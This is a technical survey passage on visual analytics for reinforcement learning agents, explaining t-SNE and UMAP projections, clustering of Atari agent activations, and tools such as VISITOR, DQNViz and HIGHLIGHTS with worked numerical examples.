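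Designers often learn how much a display can show by first putting too much in it. The second version of ActiVis had a matrix block for every operation in the model, close to a hundred in some cases, which was visually overwhelming for complex models. The final version shows activations only for the nodes that the user picks. *InconLens* (2026) is a tool for finding out why repeated runs of a language-model agent turn out differently. Experts found a dense design overwhelming, so the designers changed it to highlight the key nodes first and leave detailed analysis to a separate, linked view. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first shows a tree of the directions that an agent pursued or ruled out, and opens the papers and other artifacts from the run when a researcher selects them. *UNIPO* (2026), which explains algorithms for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning,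 uses only three coordinated views.

Plain names for the controls make a system quicker to learn. In PolicyExplainer, a system that Saulières describes, the user can ask "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" about an agent's actions, and the answers list the features of the state that affect the choice. Tabatabai and colleagues use their written forms for the same purpose, because they doubt that free exploration of many views suits people who don't know the underlying system. However, a fixed set of questions steers users towards problems that the designer foresaw.

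Rare events are harder to show in an overview. Suppose that an overview combines 1,000 episodes, and that the value estimate at step 40 is 10 in 995 of them and 0 in the other five. The average is 9.95, which is hard to tell from 10, and a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile doesn't change. Compressing a long episode to fit a screen can also hide rare events. On a timeline 500 pixels wide, 2,000 steps leave four steps to a pixel, and if an action's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for a single step, the average for that pixel is 0.7. Drawing the minimum and maximum for each pixel keeps the drop visible. Sampling can miss rare cases entirely. An error that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000.

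One remedy is to let the program flag unusual records. Vizarel draws points in the replay buffer larger when their temporal-difference error is larger. When an analyst compares selected points, it also highlights the dimensions whose standard deviation exceeds a threshold. An engineer at Facebook similarly wanted ActiVis to suggest interesting groups of inputs, a feature Kahng and colleagues left for future work.

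The choice of measure affects which decisions are flagged, as the lost Tug-of-War game shows. The agent's estimates were still near 99% at point 12. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the temporal-difference error between two estimates of 99% is zero, so a flag based on this error would probably have skipped points 11 and 12 and marked point 13. Comparing the enemy purchase that the agent predicted with the actual one would have flagged point 11, but that works only for agents that predict their opponent's moves, and many reinforcement learning agents don't.

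## Two-dimensional maps of states and activations

ActiVis, Vizarel and VISITOR all include a two-dimensional projection. To make one, the designer first chooses which vectors to compare. Comparing raw observations shows which situations look alike, while comparing a layer's activations shows which situations the network represents similarly. An algorithm then plots each vector as a point, placing similar vectors close together, and the program colours the points by class, action or estimated value. If the colours form patches, similar vectors tend to share that property.

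### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, plots the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. Its axes therefore have a meaning, but it preserves large distances better than small ones. The two most popular non-linear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, prioritize preserving small distances.

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) convert distances into probabilities. For each vector xᵢ, every other vector xⱼ receives a share that shrinks with distance:

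pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k other than i

Here σᵢ is the width of a bell curve centred on xᵢ. If σᵢ is 1 and three other vectors lie at distances 1, 2 and 5, their shares are about 82%, 18% and 0.0005%. The algorithm picks a separate σᵢ for each vector so that every vector has the same perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy of the shares in bits. Perplexity can be read as the effective number of neighbours, about 1.6 in this example. Users set the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50.

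Each pair of vectors then gets one similarity, pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n, where n is the number of vectors. The corresponding points yᵢ and yⱼ on the map have a similarity of their own:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs of different points

The algorithm starts from a small random cloud of points and moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

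C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This cost function penalizes separating close neighbours much more than placing dissimilar vectors together. If the map puts two close neighbours far apart, so that a pair with p = 0.01 gets q = 0.0001, that pair adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046, to the cost. If the map puts two dissimilar vectors side by side, so that p is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the pair's own term is about −0.0005. The function penalizes this second error only indirectly, because all the q values add up to 1 and a pair with too high a q leaves less for the others.

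The formula for q falls off more slowly than a bell curve because a plane has less room than a space with many dimensions. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. A similarity of one hundredth of the maximum corresponds to a map distance of about 2.1 with the bell curve exp(−d²), but almost 10 with 1/(1 + d²). Moderately dissimilar points can therefore move far apart, which opens gaps between groups. Much of each gap's width comes from the formula, so a wide gap doesn't mean that two groups are very different.

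*UMAP* (2018) starts from a graph that links each vector to its k nearest neighbours. A link to a neighbour at distance d has weight exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σ adapts to the local density. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm combines the weights a and b of a link's two directions into a + b − ab. It then pulls linked points together in the map and pushes each point away from a random sample of the others, which approximately minimises a cross-entropy between the graph and the map. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP doesn't need to normalise its similarities over all pairs, which helps make it faster. In its developers' benchmark, it took 87 seconds to lay out 70,000 images of handwritten digits, compared with 1,450 seconds for a fast version of t-SNE.

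### What an analyst can read from the map

Close neighbours are the most reliable part of a map. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified images of handwritten digits by giving each one the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% when they measured distance on the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% when they used only the two coordinates of a map made without the labels.

Cluster sizes in a t-SNE map indicate very little about how spread out the original points are. If every distance within an isolated cluster grew tenfold, each σᵢ would too, and the shares would stay the same, so t-SNE would draw much the same cluster.

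Distances between clusters are also unreliable. In the example above, the vector at distance 5 has a share of 0.0005%. At distance 10 its share would be even smaller, but both shares are so close to zero that they have almost no influence on the layout. The documentation of smallvis, a software package for such projections, discusses a test with three equal clusters in a row, with one gap five times as wide as the other. With 50 points per cluster, high perplexities reproduced the spacing but distorted the clusters. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried reproduced the spacing. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) nevertheless found that analysts commonly interpret such distances in projections that do not preserve them.

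*DRtool* (2025) warns that t-SNE and UMAP often produce clusters from data that contain none. UMAP's developers demonstrated a related problem with random points that filled a cube evenly. When k, the number of neighbors, was small, the map showed structure that came only from sampling noise, which they compared to seeing constellations among the stars. The maps can also miss real clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes work by Yang and co-authors, who collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning.

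*A Critical Analysis* reports that t-SNE and UMAP are still the most suitable methods for finding clusters, and that PCA is unsuitable. Even so, t-SNE and UMAP can be wrong about a particular dataset, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends validating every insight from a UMAP display by experiment. As a first check, an analyst can compute how many of the nearest neighbours of a cluster's members in the original space also belong to the cluster. Because both methods involve chance, the analyst can also repeat the layout with another random seed, as well as with another perplexity for t-SNE or another k for UMAP.

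### Clusters in the activations of Atari agents

Mnih et al. applied t-SNE to the activations of the Deep Q-Network in 2015. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) developed this into a method for analysing the behaviour of such agents, and applied it to agents for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each agent, the study recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and then applied t-SNE. The interface colours the points by value estimate, time or hand-made features such as the position of the ball. Clicking a point shows the game screen and an attribution map, and two buttons step forward and backward along the trajectory.

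A good strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so the ball can bounce above the bricks. Three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging on the left, and differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not only how it looks.

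In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. The clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. But carrying a diver did not raise the value estimates, and the agent never collected more than two, although the large rewards require six. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with roughly 100,000 for human experts. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that it learned little about divers partly because the reward for them comes late and partly because training caps every reward at 1, so a large bonus counts no more than a small one.

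They then simplified each map into a graph of 15 to 25 states, which they call a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. The algorithm groups steps by their two map coordinates and their value estimate. It also considers the steps just before and after each one, so consecutive steps tend to stay together. Each arrow represents the stretch of play that takes the agent from one group to another, with the observed probability of that move. The algorithm leaves out moves with a probability below 10%. It builds many graphs with different settings and picks one that scores well on four measures, including how closely the graph reproduces the agent's value estimates and how rarely the agent changes group.

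None of 10,000 graphs built from random groups scored better than the chosen one. This test is easy to pass, because random groups scatter consecutive steps and almost any grouping by similarity would score better.

In a more practical test, Zahavy and colleagues estimated separate transition probabilities for high-reward and low-reward episodes. They stopped following a test episode once its moves looked more like those of the low-reward group. The remaining episodes earned on average 36% more than the whole test set in Breakout, 20% more in Seaquest and 4.7% more in Pacman. The graph thus gives some warning that an episode will go badly. But the gain came from leaving out bad episodes, so the experiment doesn't show that a person who took over when the warning came would do any better.

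The groups can also make a policy look more random than it is. If one group contains two situations that call for different moves, the agent in the graph appears to choose between the moves at random. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that walks through a maze to a ball and back. The outward and return routes overlap, as they do for the corridor robot, so grouping by position mixes them. Drawing the return route as a mirror image beside the outward one made the groups match the two stages of the task.

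### Why consecutive frames form threads

Consecutive frames usually differ by only a few pixels, so a frame's nearest neighbour is often the one just before or after it, and UMAP gives that link full weight. If k is 15 and the agent makes 15 decisions a second, all of a step's neighbours may lie within about half a second of it. The graph for that part of the episode is then a chain, which appears on the map as a thread. Van der Maaten and Hinton found a similar pattern when they mapped images of 20 objects, each photographed from 72 angles. Many objects appeared as closed loops because each photograph closely resembled those from neighbouring angles.

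A thread therefore shows that the game changed gradually, but not that the network treats those steps as one activity. The same doubt may apply to the tunnel-digging clusters in Breakout, because an untrained network would probably also give similar activations to similar frames. The emulator bug is better evidence, since the value estimates matched even though the tunnel was unfinished.

An analyst can colour the points by episode to check whether they are grouped by meaning or only by closeness in time. A patch that mixes many episodes shows a recurring situation, whereas a thread in a single colour may show only that successive frames are similar. The analyst can also exclude neighbours from the same few seconds before computing the layout, or feed the same frames to an untrained network and check whether the same groups appear.

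### VISITOR's shared map

In VISITOR, the projection is the central display. Metz and colleagues chose UMAP because they found that it balanced local and overall structure better than PCA or t-SNE. They project the states from all policies and checkpoints together. With a separate map for each policy, the same game situation could land in different places, and the analyst couldn't compare the maps point by point. (DRLIVE, an earlier system for recurrent agents, also maps both game screens and hidden states.)

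Lines join successive states, and the analyst can highlight the steps just before and after a selected state. The zoomed-out map shows only the density of the points. Zooming in reveals trajectories, then single states, and finally small pictures of the game. The analyst can colour the states by reward, action or value estimate. The designers also use the actions to help compute the layout, so a patch of one action colour may partly reflect the layout method.

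The ST-DBSCAN algorithm finds candidate clusters of states that are dense in both space and time. The program outlines each cluster, and the analyst can label it after inspecting some of its states. The label applies to all the states in the cluster and appears in the other displays. Because the algorithm uses time, its clusters are naturally tight along a trajectory, so this tightness alone is not evidence that the agent has learned a distinct skill.

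Another layer shows two maps side by side, one of the observations and one of the network's activations. When the analyst selects states on either map, lines connect them to their counterparts on the other. If two situations are far apart on the observation map but overlap on the activation map, the network may not yet distinguish them. The corridor robot's two visits to the empty cell should overlap on the observation map but be far apart on the activation map.

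VISITOR can also map transitions. It subtracts each state from the next, attaches the action to the difference and projects the resulting vectors, so steps with the same action and a similar effect are close together even if they occur in different parts of the game. This could reveal an agent pushing against a wall, because its action would be "move right" but the difference between the states would be near zero.

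### How VISITOR finds decision points

Metz and colleagues added another layer to show where policies diverge. The program merges states that are closer than a chosen distance, because two video game screens may differ by a few unimportant pixels, whereas two chess games can reach exactly the same position. It then merges transitions that connect the same pair of merged states. Larger circles represent more states, and thicker lines represent more trajectories. Where the number of incoming lines differs from the number of outgoing lines, the program marks a decision point in colour.

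Suppose that three trajectories have the following positions on the map and that the program merges states less than 0.2 apart.

| Step | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | A |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.05, 0) | (1, 0.05) | B |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2.05, 0.05) | (2, −0.05) | C |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3.05, 1) | (3, −1) | D for 1 and 2, E for 3 |
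| 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0.05) | (4.05, 0) | F |

All three trajectories follow the lines from A to B and from B to C. Two then go from C to D and one goes from C to E, and both branches continue to F. C is a decision point because it has one incoming line and two outgoing ones. F has two incoming lines because the trajectories meet again there.

If trajectories 1 and 2 come from one policy and trajectory 3 from another, the split at C could come from the policies or from the environment, which also helps to determine the next state. Both policies might press "forward" at C, and a random push from an enemy might send the agent to D in two cases and to E in the third. The graph would look the same as if the policies had chosen different actions. Trajectories from a single policy can also diverge if it picks its actions at random from a probability distribution.

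Wrongly merged states create another kind of false decision point. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver on board. If it surfaces with a diver, it refills its oxygen, but if it surfaces without one, it loses a life. Suppose the submarine has a diver at C in trajectories 1 and 2 but not in trajectory 3. A consistent policy could surface in the first two and stay down in the third. If the program merges the three states because the screens look almost the same, C appears to be a point where the policy takes different actions in the same state, although its action is correct each time.

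The result also depends on the merging distance. If it were 0.04 instead of 0.2, the three states at step 1 would remain separate, and the decision point would move from C back to A. Counting lines can also miss a branch. If two lines enter a state and two leave it, the count does not change, even if trajectories that arrived together leave in different directions.

An analyst can check for these errors in VISITOR's detail view, which shows a state's image and action probabilities. Equal probabilities at C suggest that chance caused the split. If they differ, she still has to compare the original observations to confirm that the states match.

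### What eight experts did with VISITOR

Metz and colleagues tested an early version with six experts and a revised version with four, two of whom had taken part before. The experts worked on three Atari games, spending about 20 minutes on each. In Breakout they analysed one agent, in Seaquest they followed an agent through its training, and in MsPacman they compared two agents.

| Game | What the experts had to find or suggest | Successes |
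|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Critical events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | Narrow misses caused by an imprecise last move | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | A remedy: always take the most probable action | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The untrained agent as an outlier, and refilling oxygen as the critical skill | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | The need to collect divers before refilling | 2 of 5 |
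| MsPacman | Rewards that stop rising, and the reason | 6 of 6 |

Technical problems limited the Seaquest task to five people. The map may put screens with and without a diver almost on top of each other, which would explain their difficulty with the divers, but Metz and colleagues do not report testing this.

The experts made little use of the map at first. They found it hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming, and the researchers had to encourage them to zoom, filter and change the colours. Even after a detailed explanation, most of them only partly understood how positions on the map related to the game. They relied mainly on the reward curve, which they used to find interesting steps quickly, and on pictures of single states. Their success in Breakout is therefore only weak evidence that the map is useful.

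Two experts, however, first noticed the oxygen refilling in Seaquest as a pattern on the map. They also saw that the vertical position on the map roughly matched the submarine's position in the game, while the horizontal position followed the value estimate. This was useful for that map, but UMAP's axes have no fixed meaning, so an analyst would have to check these relationships again on any new map.

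The first group rated VISITOR's suitability for comparing agents at 4.4 out of 7. Metz and colleagues then added the decision points, the side-by-side maps and a list of models with their main statistics. The rating rose to 6.0, but only two experts gave one, both new to the study and both choosing 6. Because the raters were different and the new version also had better explanations, it's unclear which change helped, or whether the changes caused the increase at all. All four participants in the second round rated the decision point display, giving it an average of 5.5 out of 7, and one called it a favourite.

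### Places that no agent reached

A projection can only show recorded states. The Seaquest agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied never visited the bottom of the screen, but its map would not reveal this. The layout brings neighbouring points together wherever they come from, so an unvisited region doesn't leave a recognisable hole. Blank space on the map also doesn't mean that the agent missed a region, because t-SNE and UMAP create gaps between groups anyway. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that VISITOR cannot show unexplored states by default.

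A shared map helps a little, because it may include states that this agent never reached but another did. In the Seaquest task, the untrained agent moved mostly near the bottom of the screen, and its states formed a separate cluster. An analyst who colours the map by checkpoint can see which of the other agents entered that cluster. For situations that none of the agents reached, she needs states from another source, such as recordings of human players. In a navigation task, she can avoid the projection because VISITOR can plot the agent's real position, so a room the agent never entered appears as empty floor.

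## Aligning, grouping and summarising trajectories

A map of states can show that an agent often returns to the same situation, but a behaviour such as digging a tunnel in Breakout takes hundreds of steps. To find out how often an agent does this, an analyst has to compare whole stretches of play. Analysts usually cut each episode into segments, measure how similar the segments are, group the similar ones, and show an example from each group.

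### Segments and time warping

The simplest program cuts each trajectory at regular intervals, say every 100 steps. The segments all have the same length, but behaviours do not start and stop at the cuts. If an agent digs from step 263 to step 485, the digging falls into three segments, and only the middle one consists entirely of digging. Cutting at events such as rewards or lost lives reduces this problem, but the segments vary in length, and such events are rare in many tasks.

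To compare two segments, the program describes each as a sequence of numbers, such as the paddle's position at each step. Adding up the differences step by step would count a delay as a difference in movement. For example, x = (0, 1, 2, 2) and y = (0, 0, 1, 2) describe the same movement from 0 to 2, with y starting one step later, but their differences add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

Dynamic time warping ignores such differences in timing by letting one step match several steps of the other sequence. Let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost of matching the first i steps of x with the first j steps of y. Then

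D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1))

The three terms in the minimum cover the possible previous matches: the program has just moved forward in x alone, in y alone, or in both. It sets D(0, 0) to 0 and all other entries with a zero index to infinity, so the match has to begin at the first step of both sequences. For the example, it fills in this table:

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 1 | y₄ = 2 |
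|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ = 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ = 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The entry for x₂ and y₃, for instance, is |1 − 1| plus the smallest of its neighbours (1, 1 and 0), so it is 0. The bottom right entry is the warped distance between the whole sequences, which is also 0. In the match with the smallest total distance, x₁ pairs with both y₁ and y₂, x₂ pairs with y₃, and x₃ and x₄ both pair with y₄.

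Dynamic time warping can also hide a delay that makes the agent lose a life. Suppose the ball comes down at position 2 on the third step. The paddle in x catches it, but the paddle in y is still at position 1 and misses. Dynamic time warping treats the catch and the miss as identical. Programmers often forbid matches between steps that are too far apart in time, but here even a limit of one step leaves the distance at 0. A better safeguard is to compare the gap between the paddle and the ball instead of the paddle's position alone. The analyst can also inspect the match itself, which shows how far one sequence lags behind the other.

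Once the program has a distance for every pair of segments, it can group them. Agglomerative clustering starts with each segment in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the merges. The analyst can select a large branch for a broad group or a small one for a narrow group, without fixing the number of groups in advance.

The group's medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others, is a natural choice of example. If segments A and B are 1 apart, A and C are 2 apart, and B and C are 4 apart, the totals are 3 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so the program shows A. The medoid is a real stretch of play that the analyst can replay, whereas an average of paddle curves that turn at different moments might be a curve the agent never followed.

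### DQNViz, from five million steps to one segment

*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) applies segmentation and time warping to a Deep Q-Network that plays Breakout. A 2023 patent, *Method, system, and computer program product for implementing reinforcement learning*, describes the system in more detail. The network receives the last four screens, each 84 × 84 grey pixels, which together show the ball's direction. It estimates the return of four actions: stay, fire (which launches the ball), move left and move right. Hitting a brick earns 1 point in the bottom two rows, 4 in the middle two and 7 in the top two. The player has five lives.

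Training lasted 200 epochs, each with 250,000 training steps followed by 25,000 test steps during which the network did not change. At each test step, the system records the action, the reward, the screen, the remaining lives, whether the game has ended, whether the action was random, the network's value estimate, and the target value used in training. To save space, it stores only the pixels that differ from the opening screen. The analyst explores these records at four levels:

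| Level | Test steps | Displays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training | 5 million | Line charts of average reward, number of games, value estimates, training loss and the count of a chosen pattern; area charts of the mix of actions and of rewards |
| Epoch | 25,000 | Pie charts of actions and rewards, and a stacked bar for each episode |
| Episode | About 1,500 on average at the end of training | A curve of the paddle's position, with actions, rewards, lost lives and random actions |
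| Segment | A stretch that the analyst selects | Responses of the network's 160 convolutional filters |

In one example, the chart for the whole training shows the mix of rewards departing from the general trend in epoch 37. The episode curves for that epoch contain long stretches in which the paddle jitters or stands still. The rewards recover by epoch 38, so the analyst can treat this as a temporary lapse.

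In epoch 120, two episodes have similar mixes of rewards but different mixes of actions. An analyst can therefore learn little from action counts about how the agent earned its points, and needs to see the order of the actions.

Within a segment, the analyst can check which parts of the screen most affect each filter. One filter responded to the tunnel through the bricks in a digging segment but to the moving ball in another, so a label based on either segment alone would have been misleading.

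### Paddle curves and pattern search

The designers first drew each episode as a row of coloured dots, one per action. This did not show how the paddle moved, and it took up too much space. They also tried spirals, but episodes of different lengths produced spirals of different sizes, which were hard to arrange on screen.

Their final design plots the paddle's distance from the right wall against time. The program estimates this distance from the actions alone, since the paddle starts about three moves from the right wall and about five from the left. The curve starts at 3, and the actions left, left, stay and right take it to 4, 5, 5 and 4. If the curve is flat along the top, the agent may be staying, firing or pressing left against the wall, and the colour of the line shows which. Bars behind the curve mark rewards and random actions, and a click replays the screens from that moment.

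To find recurring movements, the system cuts the episodes into segments of 100 steps, compares their paddle positions by dynamic time warping and builds a dendrogram. Selecting a branch highlights its segments on the episode curves. One epoch has about 250 segments, which form 31,125 pairs, and comparing each pair requires a table of 10,000 entries. The whole training would produce 50,000 segments and about 1.25 billion pairs.

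The program writes each episode as a string of digits, one per step. In an action string, 0 means stay, and 2 and 3 are the two directions of movement. In a reward string, the digits are the points earned. The analyst looks for patterns in a few epochs and then searches the other epochs for them with regular expressions, which describe sequences of characters.

| Pattern | Expression | What it matches |
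|---|---|---|
| Repeating | `0{30,}` | At least 30 stay actions in a row |
| Hesitating | `(20*30*){5,}` | At least five moves one way and back, with any number of stay actions between them |
| Digging | `10+10+40+40+70+70+` | Two hits on each pair of rows from the bottom up, with a pause after each |
| Bouncing | `(70+){5,}` | At least five hits in a row on the top two rows |

The bouncing pattern became more common during training, so this network seems to have gradually learned the same tunnel strategy as Zahavy and colleagues' Breakout agent. In an episode from epoch 120, the network's value estimates rose while the agent was digging and began to fall once the ball broke through. Each brick the ball destroys leaves fewer points to earn, so this fall does not mean that the agent was playing badly.

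The expressions are approximate. The digging expression checks which rows the ball hits but not which columns, so it could match six hits spread across the wall. It could also miss a real tunnel if the ball hits a brick elsewhere during the digging. The patent allows for looser versions, which would find more of the real tunnels but also produce more false matches. The analyst can replay some of the matches to see how many are genuine.

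### From stuck games to a better rule

During testing, the agent took a random action at 5% of steps. Wang and colleagues saw in the curves that some of these actions ended useless hesitation, while others interrupted a necessary move and made the agent lose a life. They ran a series of 25,000-step experiments on the trained agent to find out when random actions help.

They began by removing random actions completely. The agent played well for about 1,080 steps, lost a life, and then stayed still for about 15,000 steps until the game crashed. It had not launched a new ball, so the screen didn't change, and the network kept choosing the same action for the same input. Most of the experts in the VISITOR study recommended a similar change to prevent narrow misses, but this experiment shows that it can leave an agent stuck.

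The researchers then wrote a rule that checks the last 20 steps. If the agent has earned nothing and has kept repeating one action or a pattern of two to seven actions, the rule inserts a random action. This broke the short loops, but the agent got stuck in a longer one, returning the ball along the same path about every 50 steps. Shortening the check to 10 steps did not help. Finally, they extended the check to the last 100 steps and to patterns of up to 50 actions, roughly the time the ball takes to travel to the bricks and back. The agent then played 12 episodes without getting trapped.

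They compared this rule with fixed rates of random actions, averaging over ten runs of 25,000 steps. The last column is the total points divided by the number of episodes.

| Random actions | Number of random actions | Episodes | Total points | Points per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 1,269.4 | 16.6 | 4,198.6 | 253 |
| 2% of steps | 492.1 | 9.9 | 3,780.8 | 382 |
| Pattern rule | 503.0 | 11.4 | 4,899.2 | 430 |

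The rule earned about 700 points more than the 5% rate, with fewer than half as many random actions. Reducing the rate from 5% to 2% raised the score per episode but lowered the total. A likely reason is that the agent lost fewer lives to badly timed moves but spent more time stuck. The rule reduced both the number of lives lost this way and the time spent stuck.

These experiments changed only how an already trained agent acted, although Wang and colleagues present the work as an improvement to training. They do not show that a network trained with the rule would learn faster or play better. The researchers also developed the rule by watching this agent fail at this game, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work for other agents or games. Even so, they are stronger evidence that a display is useful than a list of insights would be, because the analysts made a change based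 on what they saw and measured its effect. The patent also proposes changing training itself by choosing stored steps from desirable patterns more often than others, for example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for good, middling and bad experience.

### Beyond a single line of movement

The paddle moves along a line, so a chart can show its position on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal axis. The patent extends the design to Pong, where the paddle moves up and down, and suggests Space Invaders and Enduro as other suitable games. It describes more complicated games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, as likely to be difficult. In their paper on *ReLVis*, a later visual analytics system, Saldanha and colleagues (2019) also criticise DQNViz for being specialised to one environment with a small, discrete set of actions.

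Time warping works in two dimensions if the program replaces |xᵢ − yⱼ| with the distance between two points on the plane. The display is harder to adapt, because two curves, one for each coordinate, are harder to read than one. The behaviour may also not be clear from the path, since a submarine in Seaquest can follow the same route whether it is chasing a diver or fleeing an enemy.

Pattern search needs a short list of possible actions, but a robot arm might set each of seven motors to any value in a range. Dividing each range into three bands gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and a small change near the edge of a band can change the character that represents the action. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents visual summaries of long episodes for recurrent agents, but these episodes also came from games.

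### HIGHLIGHTS and the decisions with most at stake

Instead of grouping everything an agent did, a program can pick out a few moments to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments when the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own value estimates. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

If the estimates for three actions are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, the importance is 0.2, because the worst action is almost as good as the best. If they are 5, 1 and −4, the importance is 9. The measure has a weakness when there are many actions, because it depends on the worst action, which the agent might never take. With estimates of 5.0, 4.9 and −4, the importance is again 9, although the agent only has to choose between two almost equal actions. Amir and Amir suggest that future measures could use the variance of the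 estimates or the regret instead.

In the experiments, the algorithm runs 50 simulated games and keeps five clips of 40 states each. Each clip contains 29 states before the important one and 10 after it, because a single state would be hard to understand without context. The algorithm accepts any state until it has five clips, then replaces the least important clip whenever it finds a more important state. To avoid overlapping clips, it skips the next 50 states after each addition, so it can miss more important ones. For example, if a state with importance 3 enters the summary at step 100, the algorithm skips a state with importance 9 at step 130, although it may find a similar state in another game.

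The five clips can also be nearly the same. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary contains states with importance 9, 8 and 3, and a new state has importance 7 and most resembles the one with 8. The basic algorithm would replace the state with importance 3, while the variant rejects the new state because 7 is less than 8.

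Amir and Amir tested both versions on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. The agents computed Q as a weighted sum of seven features rather than with a deep network, but the algorithm needs only the Q-values. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

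| Clips compared | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and the opening of the game | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS, for the two weakest agents | 48 | 4.2 |

An odds ratio of 12 means that even odds of a correct choice with the opening clips would become 12 to 1 with HIGHLIGHTS. But the opening clips were a weak baseline. They were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early on. Random clips were a much stronger baseline. In the experiment with 40 people, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. The diverse version was significantly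 better than the basic one only for the two weakest agents.

In the same experiment, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, but they felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

The study shows that high-stakes clips can help people rank agents. Amir and Amir leave it to future work to test whether viewers can predict what an agent will do in a new situation. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) instead describes choosing examples using a model of how people generalise from them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) compare agents by summarising the disagreements between two policies, because separate summaries are a limited basis for comparison.

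### Abstracted trajectories

Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a whole episode as a few major states, mainly for people with no expertise in reinforcement learning. This shows how the episode developed from start to finish, which five clips do not.

Their program first trains a β-VAE, a network that compresses each game screen x into a short vector z and then reconstructs the screen from it. Training minimises

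L = −E[log p(x | z)] + β D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second term keeps q(z | x), the distribution of vectors that the network assigns to a screen, close to a simple standard distribution p(z). Setting β above 1 encourages each number in z to represent a separate feature, such as how many bricks remain, although some of the numbers have no clear meaning.

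The program then groups these vectors with ST-DBSCAN, as VISITOR does with its states. It converts the median of each group back into an image and connects the images in chronological order. A map shows the images as a network, and a slider below it shows them from left to right.

These pictures may not match any real frame. If the program takes the median of each number separately, the vectors (0, 5), (1, 0) and (5, 1) have the median (1, 1), which is none of the three. A reconstruction may also lose a small object such as the ball, which covers few pixels and so adds little to the training error. The vectors come from the screen, not the agent's network, so the method works for any type of agent but does not show what the agent represents internally.

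Takagi and colleagues tested the interface with nine people who had a background in computer science but not in reinforcement learning. For each of five Atari games, participants watched an animation of play and picked the matching trajectory from six candidates, produced by agents trained with different algorithms. They did this once with abstracted trajectories and once with animations of the complete trajectories.

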